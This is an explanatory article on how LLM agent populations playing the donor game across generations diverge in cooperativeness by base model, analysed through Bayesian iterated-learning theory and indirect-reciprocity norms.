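# Iterated learning, learners' priors and the divergence of language-model populations in the donor game

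## Transmission chains, priors and the donor game

Iterated learning is learning from someone who learned in the same way, as when languages pass from parents to children. Researchers now also study the process in language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of agents play the donor game, in which players choose how much to give to other players, for ten generations. Newcomers in each generation read the strategies of the most successful players before them, then wrote their own. The game and the rules of inheritance were the same for every population, but on average populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous and those running on GPT-4o grew less generous.

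The only planned difference between the populations was the base model, which here means the finished language model that a population's agents run on. (Elsewhere, the term often means a model before its final training in how to respond to people.) Why the base model should matter so much depends both on what happens to a norm as it passes through a line of learners and on when giving to strangers benefits the giver.

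### Learning down a chain

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners, each of whom learns from what the previous one produced. In the children's game of Telephone, or Chinese whispers, for example, the first child whispers a sentence to the second, each child whispers what she thinks she heard to the next, and the last child says it aloud.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett turned this into a laboratory method in 1932. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes his experiments, in which people read a text, tried to recall it, and passed their version to the next person. The texts became much shorter, until little more than the gist remained. Participants also changed them to fit what they already knew. Bartlett's English readers, for example, could make no sense of the supernatural episodes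 in Native American folk tales, so they dropped them or replaced them with more familiar events.

The errors Bartlett's readers made moved the stories toward what an English reader expects, whereas random errors would have changed separate chains in unrelated ways. In later experiments of the same kind, which Mesoudi and Whiten also review, material drifted toward the participants' gender stereotypes.

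Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, put the chain into a form that allows proofs. Each learner receives some data, *d*, such as a set of utterances or a page of advice, and infers a hypothesis, *h*, about what produced them. For a child, the hypothesis is a language; for a newcomer to a game, it might be the rule the others play by. The learner then acts on that hypothesis, and its actions become the data for the next learner. Only data pass between learners, usually in a limited amount, and this limit is called the bottleneck.

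A limited amount of data seldom settles the matter. Several hypotheses may fit the same ten utterances, and the learner has to choose among them on other grounds. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, describes how someone could do this consistently. It has three ingredients. The prior, P(*h*), is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), is the probability of seeing these data if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, P(*h* | *d*), is the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has combined the two:

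P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

The denominator, P(*d*), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. It only scales the posterior probabilities so that they add up to one.

*Model 16*, an online tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, illustrates Bayes' rule with a person who has a headache and can think of three possible causes. Dehydration and brain tumours usually cause headaches, but tumours are rare. Indigestion seldom causes headaches, but this person often has it.

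| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a headache | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydration | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.735 |
| Brain tumour | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.163 |
| Indigestion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.102 |

Indigestion was the most probable explanation beforehand but ends up the least probable, because it explains the headache so poorly. A tumour explains the headache almost as well as dehydration does, but ends up far less probable only because its prior is much lower.

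Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior more as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis than as a belief. They illustrate this with two languages whose speakers occasionally make mistakes. The more often speakers make mistakes, the more the prior influences what the learner concludes. Suppose a learner gives the first language a prior of 0.9 and then hears one utterance that fits only the second. If speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, the posterior for the first language drops to about 0.32, and the learner now favors the second. If they make mistakes 20% of the time, it drops only to about 0.69, and the learner still favors the first.

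The prior need not be innate, and the learner need not calculate probabilities explicitly. For Griffiths and Kalish, the prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to arrive at, including experience from other domains and the limits of memory. The rule describes how a learner behaves without specifying the mechanism. We can therefore speak of a language model's prior for a given prompt, meaning the distribution of answers it behaves as if it started from. Whether language models behave like Bayesian learners is an empirical question. It matters because Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain conditions, a chain of such learners gradually loses all trace of its starting point and converges to the prior the learners share.

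### Why giving needs a norm

Vallinder and Hughes used a version of the donation game, or donor game, which theorists of cooperation have studied for decades. In its general form, one player, the donor, decides whether to give up an amount *c* to provide a larger benefit *b* to another player, the recipient. Giving counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. Players meet at random and take turns in the two roles.

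Take *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, and let each player act once as donor and once as recipient. If everybody gives, each player gives up 1 and receives 2, for a net gain of 1, which is better than the 0 they each get if nobody gives. But a player who refuses while the rest give ends up with 2, and a player who gives while the rest refuse ends up with −1. Refusing saves the donor 1 whatever the others do, so each player has an incentive to free ride. If they all reason this way, nobody gives and they all end up with 0.

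Repeated meetings between the same two people can sustain giving, since a person refused today can refuse in return tomorrow. That threat is empty among strangers who may never meet again. Vallinder and Hughes paired agents so that none faced a previous partner, which left only indirect reciprocity. An agent then gives to one player because this makes a third player more likely to give to it later. This requires reputation, meaning that others can observe what a donor does and that reasonably accurate news of it reaches the donor's future partners.

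Nowak and Sigmund proposed a simple rule called image scoring in 1998. Each gift raises a donor's score, each refusal lowers it, and donors give only to recipients whose score is above some threshold. Vallinder and Hughes state the condition for this rule to hold out against players who never give: *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the donor. A donor who refuses a deserving recipient saves *c* now, but the next time that donor is a recipient, the new donor will know about the lower score with probability *q* and withhold *b*. Refusing therefore loses the donor *qb* on average, and it is worthwhile only if *qb* is less than *c*. If the benefit is twice the cost, donors have to know the score more than half the time.

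However, image scoring has a flaw. A donor who refuses to help a known free rider lowers their own score, so the next partner may refuse to help that donor. The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives this as a reason some theorists doubted the rule.

Players who give to everyone avoid that cost. Theorists call them second-order free riders, because they leave it to others to refuse free riders. As long as no one free rides by never giving, they earn exactly as much as the players who track scores, so nothing stops their numbers from growing. Once they are common, a player who never gives can exploit them, and cooperation breaks down. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024), a theoretical paper, describes scoring as a norm under which a population ends up always defecting.

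The remedy is to take the recipient's reputation into account when judging a refusal. Under the economist Robert Sugden's rule of standing, everybody begins in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone else in good standing. Ohtsuki and Iwasa later searched systematically for norms of this sort, with reputation limited to good or bad. Each norm combines an assessment rule with a behaviour rule. The assessment rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation in each of eight situations (donor good or bad, recipient good or bad, gift or refusal). The behaviour rule determines whether the donor gives under each of the four possible pairings of reputations. That makes 2⁸ × 2⁴, or 4,096, possible norms. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains that eight of them, the "leading eight", sustain cooperation that no rival behaviour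 rule can invade.

All eight norms share justified refusal, meaning that donors refuse recipients with a bad reputation and a good donor who does so stays good. Observers need more information than under image scoring. To judge a refusal, they have to know who was refused and how that person had treated others, so a single number per player is not enough. The eight norms also have a limit similar to that of image scoring. They fail if the benefit is too small relative to the cost, or if donors too often know nothing of the recipient's reputation.

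### Filtering or bending

Theory can identify a norm that would last once a population had adopted it, but this doesn't show whether a population would ever adopt one. Vallinder and Hughes set up the conditions for cultural evolution without programming reputation into their agents. Strategies varied between agents, only the half of each generation with the higher payoffs survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies.

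One expectation is that selection will improve the agents' norms over generations. Selection is change that occurs because agents with higher payoffs survive longer or attract more imitators. Agents try slightly different norms, some earn more than others, and newcomers read the strategies of the high earners. Good norms can then accumulate in small steps without anyone's foresight, and a population may end up with norms that none of its members would have devised alone.

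In the donation game, selection compares agents' payoffs within one population. Where no norm penalizes refusing to give, the agents who give least earn the most, so selecting for high payoffs would reduce giving. Selection retains givers only when enough other agents already withhold gifts from free riders. Two populations under the same selection rule could therefore diverge if they began with different strategies, so divergence alone does not rule out selection.

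The other expectation, which starts from Bartlett, is that newcomers rewrite what they inherit rather than copy it, and that each rewriting shifts it a little toward what they were already inclined to favour. If agents on one base model lean toward generosity and agents on another lean toward caution, ten rounds of rewriting would make the two populations diverge even if payoffs had no effect. A systematic difference between what one generation passes on and what the next adopts is a transmission bias. Vallinder and Hughes call it mutation bias, by analogy with genetics. (Some writers on cultural evolution use "transmission bias" for selective copying, which is nearly the opposite idea.) Such a bias does not inherently tend to improve what is passed on. *Culture without copying or selection* makes this point about convergent transformation, its term for people altering a tradition in similar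 ways, where the favoured alterations need not be the more useful ones.

An experiment on colour words shows the second process working by itself. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, taught volunteers invented words for colours from a handful of examples, then asked them to name all 330 colours in a standard array. Each person's answers supplied the examples for the next. Chains that began with random assignments of words to colours developed, within 13 generations, naming systems resembling those of languages in non-industrial societies. Since nobody scored the answers or could choose whom to learn from, this order came from the learners.

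The two processes can happen at the same time, and in most cultures they presumably do. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, studied 1,250 people, most of whom worked in chains to design virtual arrowheads for the highest possible score. The designs improved, but the learners' biases limited how much, and the chains settled between the best design and the one people tended to produce when no score was at stake. The chains did worst when these two designs differed most.

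Selection and biased transformation are much harder to tell apart when they change a trait in the same direction. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population whose members each hold a trait between 0 and 100, starting near 10. In some runs, newcomers tended to copy the highest value available. In others, they copied at random but tended to adjust the copied value slightly upward. Trait values rose to the top of the scale in both cases. Mesoudi concludes that the spread of a trait is not by itself evidence that selection spread it. The same caution applies to a population of agents whose gifts grow larger from one generation to the next.

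## The multigenerational donor-game experiment

Vallinder and Hughes posted their paper in December 2024 and had not revised it by November 2025. A three-page conference summary from May 2025 repeats the paper's figures and adds no runs. The results therefore describe three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all of which their makers have since replaced.

### One generation

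Each population consists of 12 agents running on the same base model. Before play, each agent receives a description of the game and writes its strategy in one sentence. The description includes the goal of finishing with as many units as possible and the rule that the best-performing half will survive. It leaves out the number of rounds, so agents can't plan to stop giving near the end.

Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form six pairs, and the donor in each pair gives up as much as it chooses. The recipient gets twice that amount. Donors in one round are recipients in the next. Gifts come out of what the donor has accumulated, so the stakes grow during the game.

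The donor's prompt contains its own strategy, both players' current resources and a "trace" of up to three earlier donations. In round 4, for example, a donor facing agent A sees what percentage A gave to B in round 3, what B gave to C in round 2, and what C gave in round 1. The donor learns about only one of A's own decisions. Vallinder and Hughes found, anecdotally, that the models could not use a fuller history. They gave agents the minimum information needed to recognise a justified refusal, such as A giving nothing to B after B had given nothing to C.

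The rule that no agent faces a former partner cannot hold strictly with 12 rounds and only 11 possible partners. Alternating roles reduce the possible partners to six, because two agents who donate in the same round can never meet. At most, the schedule could ensure that no agent gives to the same recipient twice. Repeat meetings probably mattered little, though, since the prompt contains no record of the donor's past dealings except what appears in the trace.

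Agents who receive in the final round have a large advantage. If every agent always gives half, the final-round recipients finish with about 577 units on average and the final-round donors with about 211. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran the game twice in each generation, resetting resources and traces in between, so that each agent was a final-round recipient once. They ranked the agents by their average score.

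### From one generation to the next

The six highest-scoring agents survive and keep their strategies, and six newcomers replace the rest. Each newcomer's prompt contains the survivors' strategies and final scores, and an instruction to modify this advice to create its own strategy.

The newcomer inherits only six sentences and six numbers, which form the experiment's bottleneck. It doesn't see how the survivors played. Its prompt also includes an instruction to make changes, so copying the best strategy word for word would violate the prompt.

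Each newcomer has six teachers, selected by their payoffs, unlike a learner in a simple transmission chain, who has one. Variation comes from the models' temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Vallinder and Hughes set it to 0.8. Each run lasted ten generations and produced 66 strategies, 12 at the start and six in each later generation. They did five runs per model, each costing about $10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $7 for GPT-4o and 9 cents for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

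### How gifts compound

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average resources agents hold after the final round. This is a reasonable measure because each gift adds to the total, but it greatly exaggerates small differences in generosity, since a recipient can give away part of a doubled gift in the next round, when that part doubles again.

To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone always gives the same fraction, *f*, of their resources. After *n* rounds, let *xₙ* be the average holding of the agents about to donate, and *yₙ* that of the agents about to receive. One more round gives:

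*xₙ₊₁* = *yₙ* + 2*f* *xₙ*

*yₙ₊₁* = (1 − *f*) *xₙ*

The first line describes the recipients, who add the doubled gift to what they had and donate in the next round. The second describes the donors, who keep what they did not give and receive in the next round. Both groups start with 10 units. If everyone gives half, the first donors drop to 5 units and their partners rise to 20. In the second round, the agents with 20 units drop to 10 and their partners rise from 5 to 25. The average holding after 12 rounds is (*x₁₂* + *y₁₂*) / 2.

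| Fraction everyone gives | Average final resources | Eventual growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 6% | 14 | 3% |
| 20% | 37 | 12% |
| 40% | 172 | 27% |
| 50% | 394 | 37% |
| 60% | 931 | 47% |
| 70% | 2,240 | 59% |
| 80% | 5,413 | 72% |
| 100% | 30,720 | 100% |

The last row matches the maximum that Vallinder and Hughes report. The growth rates come from the same recurrence, in which resources eventually multiply by *f* + √(*f*² + 1 − *f*) each round.

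Raising everyone's gifts from 50% to 60% more than doubles final resources. A population that gives 60% ends up about 64 times as rich as one that gives 6%.

Compounding also distorts averages across runs. If everyone gives 50% in one run and 80% in another, the average payoff is about 2,900. A single population would have to give about 73% to earn that much, but the average generosity across the two runs is only 65%. One very cooperative run can therefore lift a model's average curve well above what most of its runs achieved.

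None of this changes which agents survive within a population, because survival depends on rank. An agent that finishes seventh drops out whether it is 2 or 2,000 units behind.

### Three models, fifteen runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an early 2025 interview with Vallinder and Hughes on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host puts the Claude populations at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units, Gemini's at a couple of hundred and GPT-4o's at almost nothing. If giving was constant, donors gave between 73% and 79% of their resources in populations that earned 3,000 to 5,000 units, and a little over 40% in those that earned 200, a large gap but much smaller than the gap in payoffs.

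Only Claude's average rose over the generations. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o runs declined, but only slightly in absolute terms, because these populations had little to lose. If their giving fell from 20% to 6%, they would lose only about 23 units.

The Claude runs also varied widely. In the three that developed cooperation, first-generation agents gave on average 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources. In the two that didn't, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that if initial cooperation is below some threshold, a population is bound to end in mutual defection.

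Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. If initial generosity had no effect on the outcome, the two runs that failed would still be the two with the least generous starts one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes plot ten more Claude runs in a supplement, but their threshold comes from the original five. Their conclusion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities" is also hard to reconcile with two failures in five runs.

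In each model's best run, meaning the one with the highest payoffs in the tenth generation, the average donation fraction rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. These are probably relative changes rather than percentage points. Nine increases of 4.35 points would raise a starting level of at least 50% by 39 points, and a population giving about 90% would finish with well over 10,000 units. Nine relative increases of 4.35% would instead take a population from 50% to about 73%, or from 54% to about 79%. Constant giving at those levels yields roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units, in line with the podcast's figures.

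The figures come from the best runs, so they overstate how much a typical Claude population improved. They also combine the effects of selection and transmission bias. In addition, agents respond to one another, so a survivor with an unchanged strategy may give more just because its new partners do.

### From a 40% opening to a 62% opening

Vallinder and Hughes print sample strategies from the first and tenth generations, which show how the strategies changed. One first-generation Claude agent opens by donating 40%. After that it gives the average of the donations in the trace, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. If everyone followed this rule, donations would stay at 40%. Another opens with 40% but adds ten percentage points to the average, which would raise donations from round to round.

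The tenth-generation example is longer. It opens with a gift of 62% of the donor's resources. After that, it takes a weighted average of the trace, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, adds 19 percentage points, and caps the gift at 89%. If everyone followed this rule, gifts would reach the cap within the first few rounds. A recipient that gave less than 24% gets a much smaller gift, which falls to about a quarter of the donor's resources if the recipient gave nothing.

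This is enough to make refusal a bad idea. If everybody gives 89% and one agent refuses once, that agent saves 89% of its own resources. In the next round, however, its partner gives it about 25% instead of 89%, and because gifts double, the agent loses the equivalent of about 128% of that partner's resources. The partner is usually richer than the agent, because it has just received a gift. The rule still allows mild free riding, because an agent could cut its gifts to 64% and still receive the maximum.

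GPT-4o's strategies, by contrast, became less generous. The first-generation example opens with 20%, adds ten points if the recipient gave more than 50%, and subtracts ten if the recipient gave less. In a population that opens with 20%, nobody would ever qualify for the increase. By the tenth generation, the opening gift has dropped to 6%. The rule adds seven points if anyone in the trace gave more than 50%, and since gifts double, the recipient gets an extra 14% of the next donor's resources. If everyone followed this rule, that increase would not make up for giving away half of one's own resources.

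Gemini's strategies rarely mention numbers. Its first-generation example starts by donating "a moderate amount" and adjusts based on how the recipient and the recipient's partner behaved. The tenth-generation example still starts with a moderate donation but adds a "dynamic forgiveness factor" and puts more weight on the recipient's own conduct.

Strategies grew more complex for all three models, especially Claude. Some of the added complexity had no effect on play. The tenth-generation Claude example raises gifts in the final 14% of rounds, but agents don't know when the final rounds are. Another strategy has an adjustment that starts after round 15, but the game has only 12 rounds. These clauses cannot have helped agents survive, so greater length alone is not evidence that selection was improving the strategies.

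### Punishment, multipliers and shorter traces

Laboratory studies with people have found that cooperation is easier to sustain when participants can pay to punish one another. In a second set of runs, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. The prompt also warned agents that others might punish them.

When agents could punish each other, average final resources rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more of its runs improved substantially over the generations. Resources fell sharply for Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose agents punished in 14.29% of encounters. Each punishment destroys resources on both sides, so frequent punishment leaves the population with less. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, and their payoffs changed little.

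Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Each generation has 144 encounters (six pairs, 12 rounds, two games), so five runs of ten generations have 7,200, and Claude agents punished about four times in total. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to achieve higher scores, but so few punishments can hardly have directly raised payoffs across five populations. The threat of punishment may have encouraged agents to give, or the extra paragraph in the prompt may have changed how they wrote their strategies. Because Claude runs varied so much, chance could also account for some of the improvement.

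Vallinder and Hughes next varied the multiplier on gifts. With a multiplier of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, Claude populations still became more cooperative, GPT-4o populations became less cooperative, and Gemini populations changed little. This is consistent with the theory of image scoring, in which cooperation requires *qb* > *c*, which means that donors must know the recipient's record more than two thirds of the time at a multiplier of 1.5 and more than one third of the time at 3. The experiment meets both requirements from the second round on, because donors always see the recipient's last gift.

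The length of the trace made more difference. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the weak growth among Gemini agents disappeared. This may be because the longer trace lets agents tell a justified refusal from free riding, or because three donations give a better idea of how generous the population is.

The sample strategies favour the second reason. The tenth-generation Claude rule treats a recipient that has given less than 24% the same way regardless of whom it refused, so an agent that withholds a gift from a free rider is treated like a free rider. Similarly, Hughes says in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that Claude agents in preliminary experiments seemed to penalise a refusal equally whether or not it was justified. If so, the Claude populations cooperated under something closer to image scoring than to the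 more stable norms that theorists recommend.

### How far the setup determines the result

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge several limits. Real developers do not replace models in neat generations, and agents on different base models will often have to interact. The donor game is a single social dilemma, and it may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's. They also did not search widely for prompts that might suit one model better than another. Given these limits, they consider only the claim that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation to be refuted.

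In the podcast interview, Vallinder describes some informal tests of other prompts. Models told outright to cooperate did so. Gentler hints, such as a reminder that others may return a favour, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. He also tried giving every agent the same personality, defined by scores on the Big Five traits and chosen to favour cooperation. This made GPT-4o agents much more generous, but he never saw their generosity grow over the generations, as it did with Claude.

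Vallinder also tried one mixed population, which began with four agents on each of the three models and gained two newcomers on each model in every later generation. It earned slightly more than a population of only GPT-4o agents, but its payoffs declined slightly over time. His explanation is that the GPT-4o agents at first profited from the others' generosity, and that the others then wrote more cautious strategies. These results are unpublished, and Vallinder calls the prompt tests unsystematic.

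### Three explanations

Vallinder and Hughes consider three hypotheses for why cooperation grew among Claude agents but not among the others, and check them against the best run of each model.

Claude agents started out only slightly more generous than Gemini agents, but the Gemini populations ended up far poorer. It therefore seems unlikely that the gap comes just from an initial difference in generosity that carried through every later round.

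The second is that Claude agents are better at withholding gifts from free riders, which makes generous agents more likely to survive. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak. Six out of at most ten generations is not far from what coin tosses would produce.

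The third hypothesis is a transmission bias, toward generosity in Claude and away from it in GPT-4o. Newcomers in the best Claude run often gave more than the previous generation's survivors, while newcomers in the best GPT-4o run often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes present this as anecdotal because newcomers and survivors did not play against the same opponents. They write that a proper test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Their conference summary mentions evidence for the first two hypotheses but omits the third.

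Another way to test for such a bias is a neutral chain, a control run that keeps inheritance and variation but makes survival independent of payoffs. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) note that the donor-game study cannot rule out a transmission bias, and they include a neutral chain in their own experiment. Their Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solve arithmetic problems for payment. In one market, agents are fined for wrong answers, and when an agent goes bankrupt, its instructions are replaced with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. Accuracy in this market rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds.

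In the neutral chain, a program removed two agents at random each round and chose their replacements' parents at random. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the increase was not statistically significant and may have been chance, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting alone tends to improve the instructions. Without this control, they might have attributed the whole rise in accuracy in the market to selection. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control for the donor game.

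## Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at the prior

In a neutral chain, payoffs play no part, so a norm changes only through inheritance and rewriting. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, proved for the simplest version of this case that, in a long enough chain of Bayesian learners, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, no matter what the first learner saw. They gave a fuller treatment two years later.

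### What the theorem assumes

The chain has one learner per generation, and each learns only from the one before. All learners have the same hypotheses and prior. They also share a correct likelihood, meaning that the probability they assign to an action under a given norm matches how often teachers who hold that norm take that action. Each learner samples a norm from its posterior, so if the posterior for a norm is 0.6, the learner adopts it with probability 0.6. Payoffs don't affect who teaches.

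Griffiths and Kalish defend the assumption that learners sample hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability by pointing to probability matching, the well-documented tendency of people to choose each option about as often as it is likely to be right. A learner who always picked the most probable hypothesis would be right more often, but the assumption matters because chains of such learners generally don't end at the prior.

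The assumption of one learner per generation is easier to relax. Griffiths and Kalish show that the result also holds for a very large population in which each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member. The share of the population that holds each hypothesis then converges to that hypothesis's prior probability.

### Two norms and one donation

Suppose players hold one of two norms, generous or stingy. Generous players make a high donation 80% of the time and a low one 20% of the time, while stingy players do the reverse. Each newcomer watches one donation by their teacher and then adopts a norm. Newcomers' prior probability of the generous norm is 0.3.

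Bayes' rule gives the newcomer's posterior for the generous norm after each kind of donation:

After a high donation: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.632

After a low donation: (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.097

A generous teacher makes a high donation with probability 0.8, so the newcomer becomes generous with probability 0.8 × 0.632 + 0.2 × 0.097, or about 0.525. If the teacher is stingy, the probability is 0.2 × 0.632 + 0.8 × 0.097, or about 0.204. These figures and their complements form the chain's transition matrix:

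| Teacher's norm | Newcomer becomes generous | Newcomer becomes stingy |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Stingy | 0.204 | 0.796 |

With more hypotheses, the calculation is the same. The probability of moving from hypothesis *j* to hypothesis *i* is a sum over all the data the teacher might produce:

Q(*i* | *j*) = Σ_*d* P(*i* | *d*) × P(*d* | *j*)

Each learner's norm depends on earlier norms only through the teacher's, so the sequence of norms is a Markov chain.

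If many such chains all start with a generous player, 52.5% of the learners are generous after one generation. Applying the matrix three more times gives 37.2%, 32.3% and then 30.7%, which is approaching the prior.

### Why the prior stays put

A distribution over hypotheses is stationary if one more step of the chain leaves it unchanged. To check that the prior is stationary, suppose that the teachers match it, so 30% are generous. Then 38% of all donations are high (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). Of the 38% of newcomers who see a high donation, 63.2% become generous, which is 24% of all newcomers. Of the 62% who see a low donation, 9.7% become generous, which adds another 6%. The new generation is therefore also 30% generous.

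The general proof has the same two steps. First, if the teachers' hypotheses follow the prior, the data they produce have the probabilities that appear in the denominator of Bayes' rule:

Σ_*j* P(*d* | *j*) × P(*j*) = P(*d*)

Second, learners who see these data adopt hypothesis *i* with probability:

Σ_*d* P(*i* | *d*) × P(*d*) = Σ_*d* P(*d* | *i*) × P(*i*) = P(*i*)

The first equality is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(*d*). The second holds because the probabilities of all the data a hypothesis could produce add up to one.

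In the proof, P(*d*) appears once as the frequency of the data that teachers actually produce and once as the frequency that learners expect. The two cancel only if teachers and learners share a prior and learners are right about how teachers behave. Learners must also sample hypotheses from the posterior, so that the fraction who adopt a hypothesis equals its posterior probability.

The intuition behind the result is that Bayesian learners cannot expect evidence to shift their opinion in a particular direction. If they did, they would already have reason to shift it. Their posterior, averaged over the data they expect, therefore equals their prior. If the data arrive with the expected frequencies, some learners become more confident in a hypothesis and others less, and the changes cancel out.

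### Getting there from any start

The prior could be stationary without being where chains end up. In the two-norm example, the distance to the prior shrinks by the same factor in every generation. This factor is the difference that the teacher's norm makes to the newcomer's chance of becoming generous, 0.525 − 0.204 = 0.321. After *n* generations, the generous share is:

0.3 + 0.321ⁿ × (initial share − 0.3)

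When all the players are stingy at the start, the share rises to 0.204, 0.269 and 0.290. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's data are a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects every inference along the chain.

A second population with the same game, the same generous start and the same two norms, but a prior of 0.7 for the generous norm, would end up 70% generous. The two populations diverge even though neither norm has a higher payoff. The table shows how the generous share changes in each population, and how it changes in the first if newcomers see more than one donation.

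| Generation | Prior 0.3, one donation | Prior 0.7, one donation | Prior 0.3, three donations | Prior 0.3, ten donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.746 | 0.962 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.731 | 0.584 | 0.926 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.710 | 0.481 | 0.892 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.308 | 0.701 |
| End point | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A wider bottleneck slows convergence without changing the end point. The more donations newcomers see, the more reliably they identify their teacher's norm, and the less the prior influences which norm they infer. The share comes within a percentage point of 0.3 after four generations when newcomers see one donation, after ten generations when they see three, and after 77 when they see ten.

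Learners with opposite priors can therefore look alike for a while. After ten generations, about 70% of learners are generous both in the population with a prior of 0.7 and in the population with a prior of 0.3 whose learners see ten donations. The first population has settled, but the second is still becoming less generous. A short run is a good guide to the prior only if little information passes between generations or the run has stopped changing.

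Some chains never reach the prior. If generous players always gave a high amount and stingy players always a low one, a single donation would reveal the teacher's norm with certainty. Every newcomer would copy it, and each chain would keep its first norm for good. Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks. To converge to the prior, a chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of steps, and it must not cycle through hypotheses at fixed intervals. Occasional mistakes in teachers' donations are enough to connect the two norms here. However, no newcomer will ever adopt a norm with a prior of exactly zero, whatever they see.

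Even after convergence, individual chains keep switching between norms. In the two-norm example with one donation, about 14% of newcomers in each generation become stingy after learning from a generous teacher, and another 14% become generous after learning from a stingy one. These changes cancel out, so the overall share of each norm stays constant.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with a simulation of 260 simple languages. Four of them are compositional, meaning that they build each utterance from parts that stand for parts of the meaning. The other 256 assign an arbitrary utterance to each meaning. Learners used the compositional languages about half the time when those languages had half of the prior probability, and rarely when they had only 1%. The long-run frequencies were the same whether learners saw one, three or ten utterances, although with ten utterances some languages lasted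 for hundreds of generations.

This was surprising. Earlier researchers had argued that compositional languages spread because they can be learned from few examples and so pass more easily through the bottleneck. In a chain of samplers, that advantage matters only to the extent that it is part of the prior. Likewise, a cooperative norm that would make everyone richer has no advantage in such a chain unless learners already lean toward it.

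### A chain as a Gibbs sampler

Statisticians already used a procedure with the same structure, called Gibbs sampling. It draws random examples from a joint probability distribution, meaning one over several variables, when drawing from it directly is too hard. A computer starts with arbitrary values, then repeatedly redraws each variable in turn, given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the frequency of each combination of values is close to its probability under the joint distribution.

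In a transmission chain, the two variables are the hypothesis and the data, and their joint distribution is P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*). A sampler redraws the hypothesis given the data when learning from a teacher, then redraws the data given the hypothesis when acting on what they learned. Griffiths and Kalish could therefore use existing results about Gibbs samplers, including that the distance to the final distribution shrinks geometrically, as in the two-norm example.

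Because of this link, behaviour also converges along with hypotheses. From an all-generous start with a prior of 0.3, the share of high donations falls from 80% to 51%, then 42%, then 39%, and approaches 38%. With a prior of 0.7, it settles at 62%. Experimenters can't observe norms directly, so they would see convergence in the donations, which they can count.

Gibbs samplers are useful because they reveal a distribution that is hard to obtain in other ways. By the same logic, an experimenter who doesn't know people's prior could run a chain until the distribution of results stops changing and read the prior off that distribution.

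### A chain that starts at the prior

If the first learners in a set of chains draw their norms from the prior, the chains should not drift on average in either direction. In the two-norm example, a set of chains that begins 30% generous will on average be 30% generous in every later generation. This follows from the definition of a stationary distribution. As Griffiths and Kalish put it in their first paper, if one learner's hypothesis follows that distribution, so do those of all later learners.

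Because of this corollary, the interpretation of a trend depends on where the chain started. If experimenters give the first generation an unusual norm, the theorem predicts movement away from it. If the first learners instead choose norms from the same prior as later learners, a trend is due to chance or a failed assumption. First-generation agents in the donor game had no earlier strategies to inherit when they wrote their own, so they are closer to the second case.

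Chance can produce large changes when there are only a few chains. With five independent chains and a prior of 0.3, the change in the generous share between the first and tenth generations has an expected value of zero but a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

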